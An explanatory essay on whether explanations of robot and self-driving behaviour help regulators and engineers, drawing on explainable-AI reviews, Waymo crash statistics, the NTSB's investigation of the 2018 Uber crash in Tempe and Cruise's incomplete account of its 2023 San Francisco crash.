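# Whether explanations of robot and self-driving behaviour help regulators assess these systems and improve how they perform

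## What it means for a robot or vehicle to explain itself, and why that might help

An explanation of a robot's or self-driving vehicle's behaviour is any account of why the machine acted as it did, from a file of sensor readings to a sentence on a passenger's screen. The research field of explainable AI produces such accounts for machine-learning systems. Many people in the field, and some companies and rule-makers, believe that a machine with an explanation is easier to assess and improve than a black box, which outsiders can judge only by its inputs and outputs.

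Suppose a driverless taxi with a passenger brakes hard on a quiet street, though nobody is crossing. A bus shelter at the kerb has a life-size photograph of a cyclist on its glass side. Five different things could be offered as the explanation for the stop.

The car's computers will have recorded the sensor readings, the labels the software attached to them, and the commands it sent to the brakes. In this case, the records might contain the label "cyclist" at the position of the shelter, a predicted path into the lane, and a brake command a fraction of a second later. Crash investigators use records like these, as they did after the 2018 Uber crash, and engineers use them to trace faults.

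A heat map colours the regions of a camera image that most influenced a neural network's output. One way to make it is to cover a small patch of the image, run the network again, record how much the output changes, and repeat for every patch. Suppose a car brakes near a shelter that has a poster of a cyclist on it. If the heat map highlights the shelter, an engineer may suspect that the poster caused the braking. An edited image can test this. A second program removes the cyclist from the poster and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. If the network's output no longer includes braking, the poster made the difference. Engineers are the usual readers of both heat maps and edited images, though a certifier (someone who decides whether a type of vehicle may go on the road) could ask to see the same edit on a few hundred scenes. Both are after-the-fact explanations, which a separate method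 produces once the system has acted.

Passengers get a simpler explanation. A model that can produce text might display "Slowing for a cyclist" on the screen, and some newer driving models write out their reasoning before they act. The company's staff also write explanations for regulators or newspapers, which might describe a cautious response to an ambiguous object. Such a description could be true and still leave out how the software arrived at the brake command. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, a systematic review by Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), calls a decision justifiable if someone can say why it was a good one, without necessarily saying how the system computed it.

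Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving*, argue that passengers and backup drivers should be able to understand a vehicle's decisions during the trip, as should regulators and accident investigators when something has gone wrong. But an explanation that quickly reassures a passenger may be useless to an investigator who wants timings to a tenth of a second, and vice versa.

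### Separate modules or one network

How much a person can read inside a driving system depends on its design. In a modular design, separate programs do separate jobs. Perception turns camera, radar and laser readings into a list of objects and their positions. Prediction and planning estimate where those objects will go and choose a trajectory, which is a timed path for the next few seconds. Control turns the trajectory into steering and braking. A person can read what each program passes to the next. An engineer looking into the stop at the bus shelter could open the object list, find a cyclist where there is only a poster, and conclude that perception was at fault, not planning.

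An end-to-end design replaces most of that chain with a single neural network that engineers train to go from camera image to path. The network contains millions of numbers with no labels to show what they represent. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) compare the two designs in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. In a modular system, errors are easy to locate, but an error in one module, such as a wrong object list, affects every module that depends on it. A single network is simpler and needs less computation, and all its internal stages serve the final driving task, but engineers have trouble finding where it went wrong. They report that the automotive community generally regards this as a trade-off between safety and explainability.

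Kuznietsov and colleagues draw almost the opposite conclusion from the same contrast. They argue that single networks are harder to interpret, so ensuring their safety is harder too. The two views can both be right if the first takes "safe" to mean driving well and the second takes it to mean being able to demonstrate that, which is what a regulator needs.

Some builders compromise by training one network that also produces readable by-products as it runs, such as a map of the road and nearby vehicles seen from above. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that these by-products are not guaranteed to be reliable and cannot directly explain the network's decision. Even when the map is correct, the network may not have used it to choose the vehicle's path.

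### The argument in three steps

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the behaviour, and plausible if it convinces a human reader. A false explanation can be as convincing as a true one. Most passengers would accept "Slowing for a cyclist" even if the car had slowed for another reason. Kuznietsov and colleagues are most concerned about attention weights, numbers inside many networks that set how much each part of the input counts. Researchers often display these weights as though they were reasons. Such displays can look right but be wrong, leading people to trust the system too much or too little. Kuznietsov and colleagues discuss a project by Zhang and colleagues in which written explanations raised people's trust in the vehicle, although the explanations did not necessarily correlate with its decisions.

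The argument that explanations help regulators and improve machines depends on three claims: the explanation is faithful, an assessor who has it judges the system better than one who has only the behaviour, and what the assessor finds leads to a repair that works. As the bus shelter example shows, each claim can fail while the other two hold, so a faithful explanation is not necessarily a useful one.

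Suppose a car brakes at a bus shelter and a heat map highlights a cyclist pictured on it, but the network was responding to low sun flaring off the glass. The explanation is unfaithful, yet an assessor could still use it to predict correctly that the car will brake at bus shelters. Engineers who retrain the network on thousands of shelter scenes may well fix the fault, because those scenes contain the flare too. That fix would depend on luck, and the car might still brake when the sun flares off a shop window.

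Suppose the car's recorded data are accurate and complete, but the certifier has already refused approval after watching the car stop for posters on a test track. The data confirm that decision without changing it, so they do not help the assessment, even though the engineers later use them to find and fix the fault.

If the explanation is instead true, the certifier learns from it that the software does not distinguish pictures of people from people standing still, a flaw no track test had revealed. The company responds by having the car ignore human shapes that don't move. The car no longer stops at bus shelters, but it is now more dangerous to anyone waiting at the kerb to cross.

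Proving that a heat map is faithful therefore does not show that it helps any certifier reach a better verdict, and a certifier's satisfaction with the heat map is not evidence that it is faithful.

### What the proponents offer

The review by Kuznietsov and colleagues makes the fullest case for explanations in driving. They searched three databases in September 2023, selected 84 papers, and sorted the methods into five groups by how they contribute to safety and trust. They also acknowledge the drawbacks of each.

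| Contribution | How it works | Claimed benefit | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable design | The driving software is itself readable, for example a decision tree over named manoeuvres | May allow formal proof of safety claims | Takes a great deal of expert knowledge to build, and AI expertise to read |
| Interpretable surrogate models | A simple, readable model imitates the opaque one | Thorough analysis of perception errors | Explanations can be inconsistent or incorrect; no formal guarantee of safety |
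| Interpretable monitoring | A readable model checks the opaque one's output | Works alongside existing systems | Costs computing time; too simple a monitor misses unsafe actions |
| Auxiliary explanations | The opaque model yields extra information as it runs, such as a heat map | Cheap, and suits most systems | Usually reveals too little to improve safety or trust; can look plausible and be wrong |
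| Interpretable safety validation | A readable program invents dangerous behaviour by other road users, to test the car | Finds failures before release | New scenarios are hard to generate; too slow to run in the car |

Monitoring and validation hardly depend on anybody reading an explanation. A monitor can block an unsafe manoeuvre without anyone looking at the reason, and a generator of difficult test scenarios tests behaviour. The claim that explanations help people assess and repair a driving system rests mostly on surrogate models and auxiliary explanations, the two kinds with the worst record for faithfulness. Kuznietsov and colleagues accept this, judging the common after-the-fact methods to be neither consistent nor necessarily correct, and useful for building explanations but not sufficient for regulation or the courts.

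In one of the collection's encouraging cases, Nowak and colleagues worked on a network that finds charging stations for electric buses. They used heat maps to spot detections that relied on irrelevant parts of the image, then added training data to address the problem, which made the network more robust. The work covers nearly every step from explanation to working repair, but the task was narrow and there was no comparison group of engineers working without the heat maps.

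Such comparisons are rare. The review's tables mark only seven papers as having run a user study, and the review criticises this literature for leaving many of its motivating claims untested. It included papers that gave safety or trust as a motive and proposed a concrete system, whether or not they showed that the system made driving safer. Atakishiyev and colleagues likewise concede in their 2024 paper that automotive researchers have not yet rigorously explored the safety benefits of explanations.

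Kuznietsov and colleagues nonetheless conclude that explainable AI is essential for safe and trustworthy driving. They base this largely on matching explanations to requirements, such as transparency and accountability, in the European Commission's ethics guidelines and an American risk-management framework. This shows that explanations can help meet the requirements, but the review has little evidence on whether vehicles that meet them crash less.

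### Making the model itself readable

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks it is a mistake to explain opaque models after the fact. Her 2019 paper, *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, urges developers to build readable models instead. Her reasoning is hard to fault as far as it goes. An explanation simpler than the model must differ from it somewhere, because one that matched it everywhere would be the model. An assessor who relies on such an explanation therefore has two sources of uncertainty, the system and the explanation. A readable model removes the second, because the model is its own explanation and the two cannot differ.

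Rudin also disputes that opaque models perform better, and Kuznietsov and colleagues cite the paper when they concede that there is arguably no trade-off between interpretability and performance. They give Chaghazardi and colleagues' traffic-sign recogniser as an example of the readable approach. It extracts features such as colour and shape, then learns logical rules over them, and it withstood deliberately misleading inputs better than rival methods did. A cyclist detector built the same way might require wheels, a rider and some depth in the laser readings. If a vehicle mistook a poster for a cyclist and stopped, anyone could check which of those conditions the poster had met.

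Readable-by-design models are hard to scale to driving, because somebody has to define the concepts and often label training data with them, and a street contains far more things than a set of traffic signs. Kuznietsov and colleagues found no readable-by-design method for end-to-end driving, and they point out that a system made entirely of readable parts can be too big for anyone to trace. Rudin's case for readable models looks strongest where the inputs are few and already have names, such as a borrower's income and debts. It looks weakest for networks that take in raw video, which is the direction much of the industry has taken. Adding a readable monitor to an opaque driving system partly addresses Rudin's concern, because people can at least understand the final check.

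### Judging by behaviour alone

Others would do without explanations. Driving examiners don't need to know how a candidate's brain works, and drug regulators have approved medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understood, because trials showed that patients did better on them. On this view, regulators should likewise test vehicles and count their crashes, and leave the inner workings to the makers. They argue that injuries come from behaviour, and that relying on crash rates avoids the risk of accepting an explanation that sounds plausible but misdescribes how the vehicle made its decision.

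The evidence for this position is stronger than it was a few years ago. The robotaxi company Waymo publishes crash figures drawn from reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death, than a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas.

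TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an outside body, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, also found a large advantage. The robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Neither result required an understanding of the software.

Crash statistics can be disputed. The institute found that Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco was only 35% lower, the smallest gap among the cities listed in ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, a larger reduction than in Phoenix or Los Angeles, but the two figures cover different kinds of crash. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also note that the cars keep to city streets mapped in advance, so their record is a poor guide to country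 roads.

The proponents' main reply concerns rare events. Deaths are so infrequent per mile that a fleet can drive for years without settling whether it is safer than people in the respect that matters most. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out the distances. Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile and R = 1 − F the chance of getting through that mile without one. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then R multiplied by itself n times. If a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of such a clean run, then a clean run gives 95% confidence that the fleet is no deadlier than they are. Solving for the distance, with C as the level of confidence, gives

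n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

At the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to drive that far. The rate has since fallen to an estimated 1.02 for early 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities in First Half*, and this lower human death rate raises n to about 294 million miles.

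These figures assume no deaths. A single death raises the requirement to about 465 million miles. Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers, rather than just no worse, takes far more driving. For a fleet whose true death rate is 20% lower, Kalra and Paddock calculate 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for their hundred cars. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper from the engineering society SAE, lists estimates from Mobileye and Volvo that are also in the billions, and objects that all such models use a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. This objection applies to the 11 billion figure but not to the simple formula above, which doesn't use a bell curve.

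In 2016 this looked like a nearly conclusive argument against relying on road statistics, but it no longer is for a large fleet. Waymo had driven just over 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, according to Quartz, so it added about 50 million in the following three months. At that pace it would have passed 294 million in August. Injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, and Kalra and Paddock estimated that it would take 161 million miles to establish a 20% improvement in the injury rate. Waymo has driven well beyond that, and its improvement is much larger than 20%. The company still considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result on deaths. It also advises against using the national average as a benchmark, because crash rates vary so much by location.

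The reply still applies to the next decision a regulator or company has to make. Crash totals combine every version of the software that has been on the road, and Waymo acknowledges that splitting them by version weakens the statistics. At the human rate, about a tenth of a death would be expected over 10 million miles. A new release ten times as deadly as human drivers would still have a better than one-in-three chance of driving that far without a death. Waymo bases its decision to release software on tests and a safety case, not on the crash figures, which come later. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

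Even so, a shortage of test miles is a reason to gather more evidence, but does not by itself show that explanations are needed. The remedies Kalra and Paddock suggest include mathematical modelling and several ways of observing more behaviour: accelerated testing, simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies. Waymo used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

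An explanation could provide more information about each event. The stop at the bus shelter hurt nobody, so it doesn't appear in the death statistics. A faithful explanation of the stop would reveal a fault in how the software recognises people, long before that fault had killed enough people to affect the death rate. A test scenario could reveal the same fault only if someone had already thought to include a poster.

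## How investigators used the car's records after the 2018 Uber crash

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was crossing away from any crosswalk, on a street with working lights. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had added its own sensors and software. The software was driving, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

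The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents and can recommend changes but not order them, spent twenty months on the case. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a table showing how the software classified Herzberg and predicted her path at each moment.

### The last six seconds

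The car was travelling at 44 mph, just under the speed limit, when its radar detected Herzberg about 350 feet ahead. The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. After the radar detection, it based its labels on data from the lidar, a roof sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | What the car did |
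|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar made the first detection |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | Lidar registered a new object |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | No response |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | No response |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and other | Switched between standing still and the left lane | No response |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | No response |
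| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | No response |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Steering plan no longer possible; software withheld braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Alert sounded; software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Operator turned the wheel, at 39 mph |

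The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed by a few miles an hour by then, but only for a right turn at the next junction.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical paper in the case file, describes the rules behind the software's predictions, which otherwise look erratic. The software predicted an object's path from a goal that depended on the object's label and from the positions where the sensors had already detected it. It gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It gave an "other" object no goal and treated it as stationary. Whenever a label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions.

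Each time the software relabelled Herzberg, it treated her as a new object with no past, usually one standing still in a lane the car wasn't using. When a label lasted long enough for a new prediction, the software predicted that she would move along the left lane with the rest of the traffic. Her positions over five seconds would have shown her crossing the road, but the software never used more than a few of them together. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

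The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. That label might have helped. Although the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk, it could use a person's measured speed to predict a crossing if the label stayed the same.

The software then applied its emergency braking rules. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.71 g), or for braking that built up faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second to check that the hazard was real and give the operator a chance to step in. Uber called this "action suppression" and said it had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. No alert sounded when the delay began. When it ended, the car braked hard only if that could still prevent the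 collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

The one-second delay probably mattered less than the failed predictions. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the car about 73 feet from Herzberg when the delay began. Under the limit then in place on how fast braking could build up, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full emergency braking, and it had 1.2. Even without the delay, it would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, or at 20 to 25 mph with the faster build-up that Uber later allowed. A correct prediction three seconds earlier would have left the car room to stop.

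### Why the records counted as an explanation

Because Uber's system was modular, investigators could see that the sensors had detected Herzberg in good time and that the system had reported no faults. They could also see the changing labels, the wrong predictions that followed, and the one second in which the system did not brake. They could trace both the predictions and the lack of braking to rules that someone at Uber had chosen.

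The final report's explanation was more exact than the one available in the first months. ISHN's *Self-driving Uber had six seconds to avoid fatal collision*, a trade-press summary of the NTSB's preliminary report, gives Uber's statement that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control, to reduce erratic driving. That was roughly right but too broad, because the software could brake at up to 0.71 g, and the final report identifies the two conditions that stopped it from doing so. An engineer could use the final report to find specific rules to change, but could do little with the earlier explanation except switch emergency braking on.

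Investigators could not rely on the log alone. It shows a predicted path jumping from one lane to a fixed point, but explaining the jump requires knowing the rule about discarding earlier positions, and investigators presumably learned that rule from Uber. Uber's chief of staff for self-driving sat on the NTSB's vehicle automation group, and the company supplied a summary of the data and, at investigators' request, a playback of the sensor readings. The NTSB found that the car's recorded motion matched data from Volvo's own modules. Those modules held nothing about labels or predicted paths, so the NTSB depended on Uber, the company under investigation, for that information.

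Nobody established what in the lidar data made the software switch between "vehicle" and "other", or why it never settled on "pedestrian". At one point the final report attributes the missing label to the lack of a crosswalk. Elsewhere it says the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks but did not expect them to cross. In *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality*, a commentator recalls suggesting straight after the crash that the bicycle may have confused the classifier. The records are consistent with that guess but don't prove it.

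### The operator, the company and the state

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the software, as the probable cause of the crash. She was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of its operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors, all stemming from an inadequate safety culture. It then listed Herzberg's decision to cross there, with methamphetamine in her blood, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Only two of the report's nineteen findings identify particular faults in Uber's driving software.

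The evidence about the operator came from other sources. A camera facing into the car showed that she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. She told investigators that her own phone had been in her purse and that she had been looking at the tablet operators used to communicate with the driving system. Investigators were able to check this explanation against records, which contradicted it. The tablet's log showed no interaction for the last nineteen minutes, and a streaming service's records showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip.

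The car's sensor log helped investigators reach one finding about the safety driver. They combined its record of where Herzberg and the car were at each moment with a sight-line study and braking tests, and concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

Investigators used interviews, policies and staff records to identify the company's failings, which they could not have found in even a faithful log of the car's labels and predicted paths. Uber had no safety division and no formal safety plan. It had cameras on its operators but rarely reviewed the video, and about five months before the crash it had cut the crew from two people to one. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing with an operator on board.

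### What Uber changed

Uber stopped road tests the day after the crash and resumed them in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then Uber had changed each of the rules described above. The software kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing anywhere. Uber had also removed the one-second delay. The car could brake hard to make a crash less severe as well as to avoid one, and its braking could build up four times as fast.

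Uber also began leaving the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking on. It had disabled the braking because the two sets of radars might interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Uber put a second person back in the car, installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and set up a separate safety department.

At the NTSB's request, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. The company reported that this version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian when she was 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross. It reported that the software then began braking more than four seconds before impact, early enough for the car to avoid hitting her.

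Uber's test is good evidence that the new software handles this crash better, but weaker evidence that the investigators found the right faults. The new version also contained changes they did not discuss, and it got the label right early on. If the label was correct and stable from the start, the rule about keeping earlier positions may have made no difference. A better test would have rerun the old software with only that rule changed, to see whether it braked. The NTSB describes no such test, and it relied on Uber to run the one it does describe.

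The NTSB also notes that Uber had planned some changes before the crash, so the investigation did not prompt all of them. Uber reported no rise in false alarms after removing the delay, but its cars were then driving at 25 mph, and the delay had been designed for a car that drove at up to 45 mph. Another developer later acquired the division, so its cars never built up a road record that could show how the changes affected performance.

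### What became of the recommendations

The NTSB's six recommendations dealt with safety management and the oversight of testing, not with the software or the recording of data. The NTSB asked Uber to finish building a formal system for managing safety. It asked Arizona to make companies apply before testing and to have experts review the applications, and it asked the association of state motor-vehicle administrators to urge other states to do the same. It asked the regulator NHTSA to make developers submit a report on their own safety measures, and to evaluate those reports.

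NHTSA (2020) declined, replying that developers had not agreed on how to judge such reports and that voluntary disclosure was the quickest way to achieve transparency and safety. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Committee Looks at Federal Roles in AV Safety* explains that the transport department must answer the NTSB in writing but need not follow its recommendations. The department's agencies must also weigh the costs and benefits of a new safety rule, while the NTSB can recommend one without doing so.

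In a letter to the federal truck-safety agency, the NTSB (2023) listed both of its recommendations to NHTSA as open, with an "unacceptable response", and was still waiting for Arizona to reply. The state administrators' association had done what the board asked by the end of 2020. The board closed its recommendation to Uber in April 2024, according to its web page *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, which gives no closing date for the other four. NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) proposed a national scheme for evaluating self-driving vehicles, but this too would be voluntary.

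The disputed reports are a kind of explanation, in which a company describes its whole approach to safety. The NTSB considers their benefit very limited. It argues that many contain no meaningful technical information because nobody at NHTSA evaluates them.

Pennsylvania did act, issuing guidance in July 2018 that state officials told the NTSB was strongly influenced by the crash and the way Uber ran its tests. For tests above 25 mph, the guidance asks for a second person in the car or extra training for a lone operator. This responds to the fact that the operator in Tempe was alone, and writing it required no knowledge of how the software predicted paths.

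### Whether footage and track tests would have been enough

The car's records showed that its radar had detected Herzberg from 350 feet, which ruled out darkness as the reason the software failed. The forward camera video alone would have been misleading, because Herzberg becomes visible in it only about two seconds before the impact, and a viewer could reasonably conclude that neither a person nor a machine had time to stop. Four nights after the crash, the police drove the same car slowly towards an officer standing with a bicycle on the same stretch of road, and the driver could see her from 637 feet.

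Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard Volvo XC90 at the Tempe car's speed towards a dummy crossing its path with a bicycle. The Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it. Volvo also simulated the crash with twenty variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle, assuming perfect sensors. The factory braking system avoided her in seventeen and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three. These black-box results make a strong case that Uber had switched off a system that might have saved her life.

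The same test on Uber's car would very likely have exposed the danger before anyone died. The need for it was already known, because Uber's operators routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks and practised for them with motorised dummies. A certifier who saw the car drive into a dummy would have had enough reason to keep it off the road, even without access to its records.

Uber's engineers could not have learned from the test what to repair. A car that fails to brake may have missed the dummy, mislabelled it, predicted the wrong path or withheld braking, and three of these four kinds of failure occurred in the Tempe crash. Engineers could narrow the possibilities by varying the test, but they would have to choose the right variations. For example, the car might have consistently labelled a dummy without a bicycle as a pedestrian, predicted its path correctly and passed the test.

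### The same crash with a single network

If a single network trained end to end had been driving, investigators would still have had the sensor recordings, the speeds, the brake commands and the video of the operator. They would not have had the labels the system gave Herzberg or the path it predicted for her, except perhaps as by-products that the network might not have used to steer. Replaying the recording with the bicycle edited out could have shown whether the bicycle affected the network's driving, but engineers would have had no line of code to correct. They would have had to retrain the network on more crossings of this kind and test whether it had improved. Investigators could have found a rule such as the one-second delay just as easily, provided engineers had written it as a separate check on the network's output.

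The 2018 Tempe crash applies less directly to today's self-driving cars. In 2019 Waymo was the only company with California's permission to test with nobody in the car, and it had not yet started. The probable cause in Tempe was an operator who wasn't watching, which has no direct equivalent in Waymo's robotaxis now that they run without a human driver. Much of the industry has also moved from hand-written prediction rules towards trained networks.

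Uber had such complete records because it was still using recordings from its test cars to develop its software. No federal rule required it to keep them. The NTSB (2026) again listed the lack of federal data-recording requirements as a safety issue in a report on crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system.

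## How Cruise's account of its 2023 crash misled regulators

Five and a half years after the Tempe crash, a driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a woman, stopped, and then drove on, dragging her underneath. The taxi belonged to Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors. Cruise's managers knew about the dragging within a day, but the company left it out of its spoken and written accounts to its regulators.

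Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to study what the car did in the crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to study what the company told officials. Cruise (2024) then filed both reports with a California regulator, with parts of Exponent's blacked out.

### The crash

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, the Cruise car and a Nissan set off side by side from a green light at Market Street. A pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She had passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's when the Nissan hit her at about 22 mph. It carried her on its bonnet and roof, then threw her into the Cruise car's lane.

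The pedestrian landed 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. Exponent calculated that this was the last moment when braking could have prevented contact. The car began braking about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. Its left front wheel ran over her, and it stopped 1.78 seconds after first touching her, for less than a tenth of a second. It then dragged her forward about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph, before its final stop.

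Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, but that an attentive driver would have felt the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

### Why the car pulled over

After a collision, Cruise's software estimated which side of the car was hit and how severe the impact was, then chose a response. In this crash it should have chosen an emergency stop, but it chose an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over to get out of traffic.

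The software located the impact from the position of whatever it had been tracking just beforehand. The woman was low on the ground in front of the car, and only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, was in view of its lidar. The software therefore placed her at the side of the car and recorded a side impact, which called for the milder response.

A mistake in the car's map made matters worse. The car was already in the outermost lane, where this kind of stop is supposed to end, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled on the map, so the software rejected the spot and moved the car on.

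In the Tempe crash, the software kept changing its label for the pedestrian, which spoiled its predictions. Cruise's software also lost track of how to classify the woman its car dragged, but Exponent ruled this out as a cause of the dragging because the software's collision-response rules treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person.

The car finally stopped because one rear wheel was turning out of step with the others and the software treated this as a malfunction, not because it had detected the woman underneath. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly said the next day that it was good the car had stopped after 20 feet, since it was programmed to travel up to 100 feet or a full block while looking for a place to pull over.

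The record of a side impact therefore accurately explained why the car pulled over, but it misdescribed the collision. Anyone who read it without seeing the video would have found a plausible account of a car moving out of traffic after a minor collision.

Exponent's engineers inspected the car and went through the recordings frame by frame, but their evidence came from Cruise. They used Cruise's software to review the recordings and could not guarantee that the data were complete. The public copy of their report blacks out most of the detailed analysis of the pull-over, so outside engineers cannot check that analysis.

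Cruise used the findings of its own analysis before Exponent had finished. In early November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles, telling NHTSA that the software had wrongly recorded a side impact. It said an updated version would have kept the car still in this crash.

### What Cruise knew the next morning

At 3:45 a.m. on October 3, Cruise's director of systems integrity worked out from the car's data that it had moved with the pedestrian trapped underneath. He posted this in a company chat channel with 77 employees. A 45-second video from nine of the car's cameras, which showed the dragging, had been ready since 2:14 a.m., but staff did not get a link to it until 6:28. More than 100 employees heard about the dragging at meetings that morning.

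Before a call with NHTSA, one of Cruise's lawyers described the car's second movement as the "biggest issue", according to a colleague's notes. The team drafted an explanation that the collision had been classed as minor and that the car was designed to pull over in response. Cruise had this incomplete explanation ready before its first meeting with a regulator. The team planned to play the video but give the explanation only if somebody asked.

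### What each authority heard and saw

Cruise dealt with two state regulators as well as NHTSA. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses passenger services.

| Authority | What happened on October 3 | Full video received | Written accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Video call at 10:30 a.m.; Cruise did not mention the dragging, and the video cut out before it | October 3 | Two reports in October left the dragging out; a report on November 3 included it |
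| California DMV | Meeting at 11:30 a.m.; Cruise did not mention the dragging, and the two sides dispute what the video showed | October 13 | An email sent before the meeting left it out |
| CPUC | Phone call at about 12:30 p.m.; Cruise did not mention the dragging | October 19 | An answer on October 19 mentioned the pull-over but not the dragging |
| City transport, police and fire officials | Meeting at 3:30 p.m.; the full video played properly, and officials asked about the second movement | Shown at the meeting | |

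Before the call, NHTSA had asked by email how the car moved before and after the impact. During the call, the director's home internet connection kept failing. At least two participants recalled that he also paused the video at the impact to take questions and never restarted it.

Cruise sent NHTSA the video file at 1:40 that afternoon, and about an hour later it filed the crash report due within one day. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the report. He sent it for approval to colleagues, including two lawyers who did know, but the filed version did not mention the dragging. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a settlement signed in September 2024, notes the form's request for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". In the ten-day report, Cruise said it had nothing to update. It did not include the dragging until November, after General Motors urged it to.

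It is less clear whether Cruise showed the DMV the full video. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the video Cruise showed ended at the car's first stop. Most of the Cruise employees who attended told Quinn Emanuel that Cruise had shown the full version, but one agreed with the DMV, and a search of the director's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thinks Cruise probably played the full video and that connection problems may well have hidden the end. It also calls the question irrelevant, because nobody from Cruise told the DMV about the dragging. According to Bloomberg News, the DMV found out from NHTSA.

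In a sworn statement filed by the CPUC (2023), the CPUC analyst who took Cruise's call says Cruise's representative told her that the car had stopped immediately. She also says he did not offer her any video, but he says he did and she declined. Cruise's internal messages from before the dispute give his account some support.

City officials and NHTSA's staff could see the whole video, and neither needed Cruise to tell them that the car had dragged the woman. At the meeting with city officials, Cruise had the same director play the same video, and again nobody from the company brought up the dragging. This time the video played without trouble. Officials watched it as many as six times and asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath, and Cruise said yes. NHTSA's staff discovered the dragging by watching the file they had received.

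Regulators needed Cruise to tell them why the car moved after the collision. When state officials asked on October 16, Cruise replied, according to its own notes, that the collision had triggered a "minimal risk condition", an industry term for a safe stop, in which the car pulls to the side of the road. The reply was accurate, but it left out that the software had mistaken a frontal impact for a side impact.

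### A faulty car and an incomplete account

The software's mistake did not cause Cruise to leave out the dragging. Cruise could still have left it out if the car had recorded the impact correctly and dragged the pedestrian because of some other fault. If Cruise had told regulators everything that morning, they would have known how dangerous the car's behaviour was before anyone had traced it to the side-impact error.

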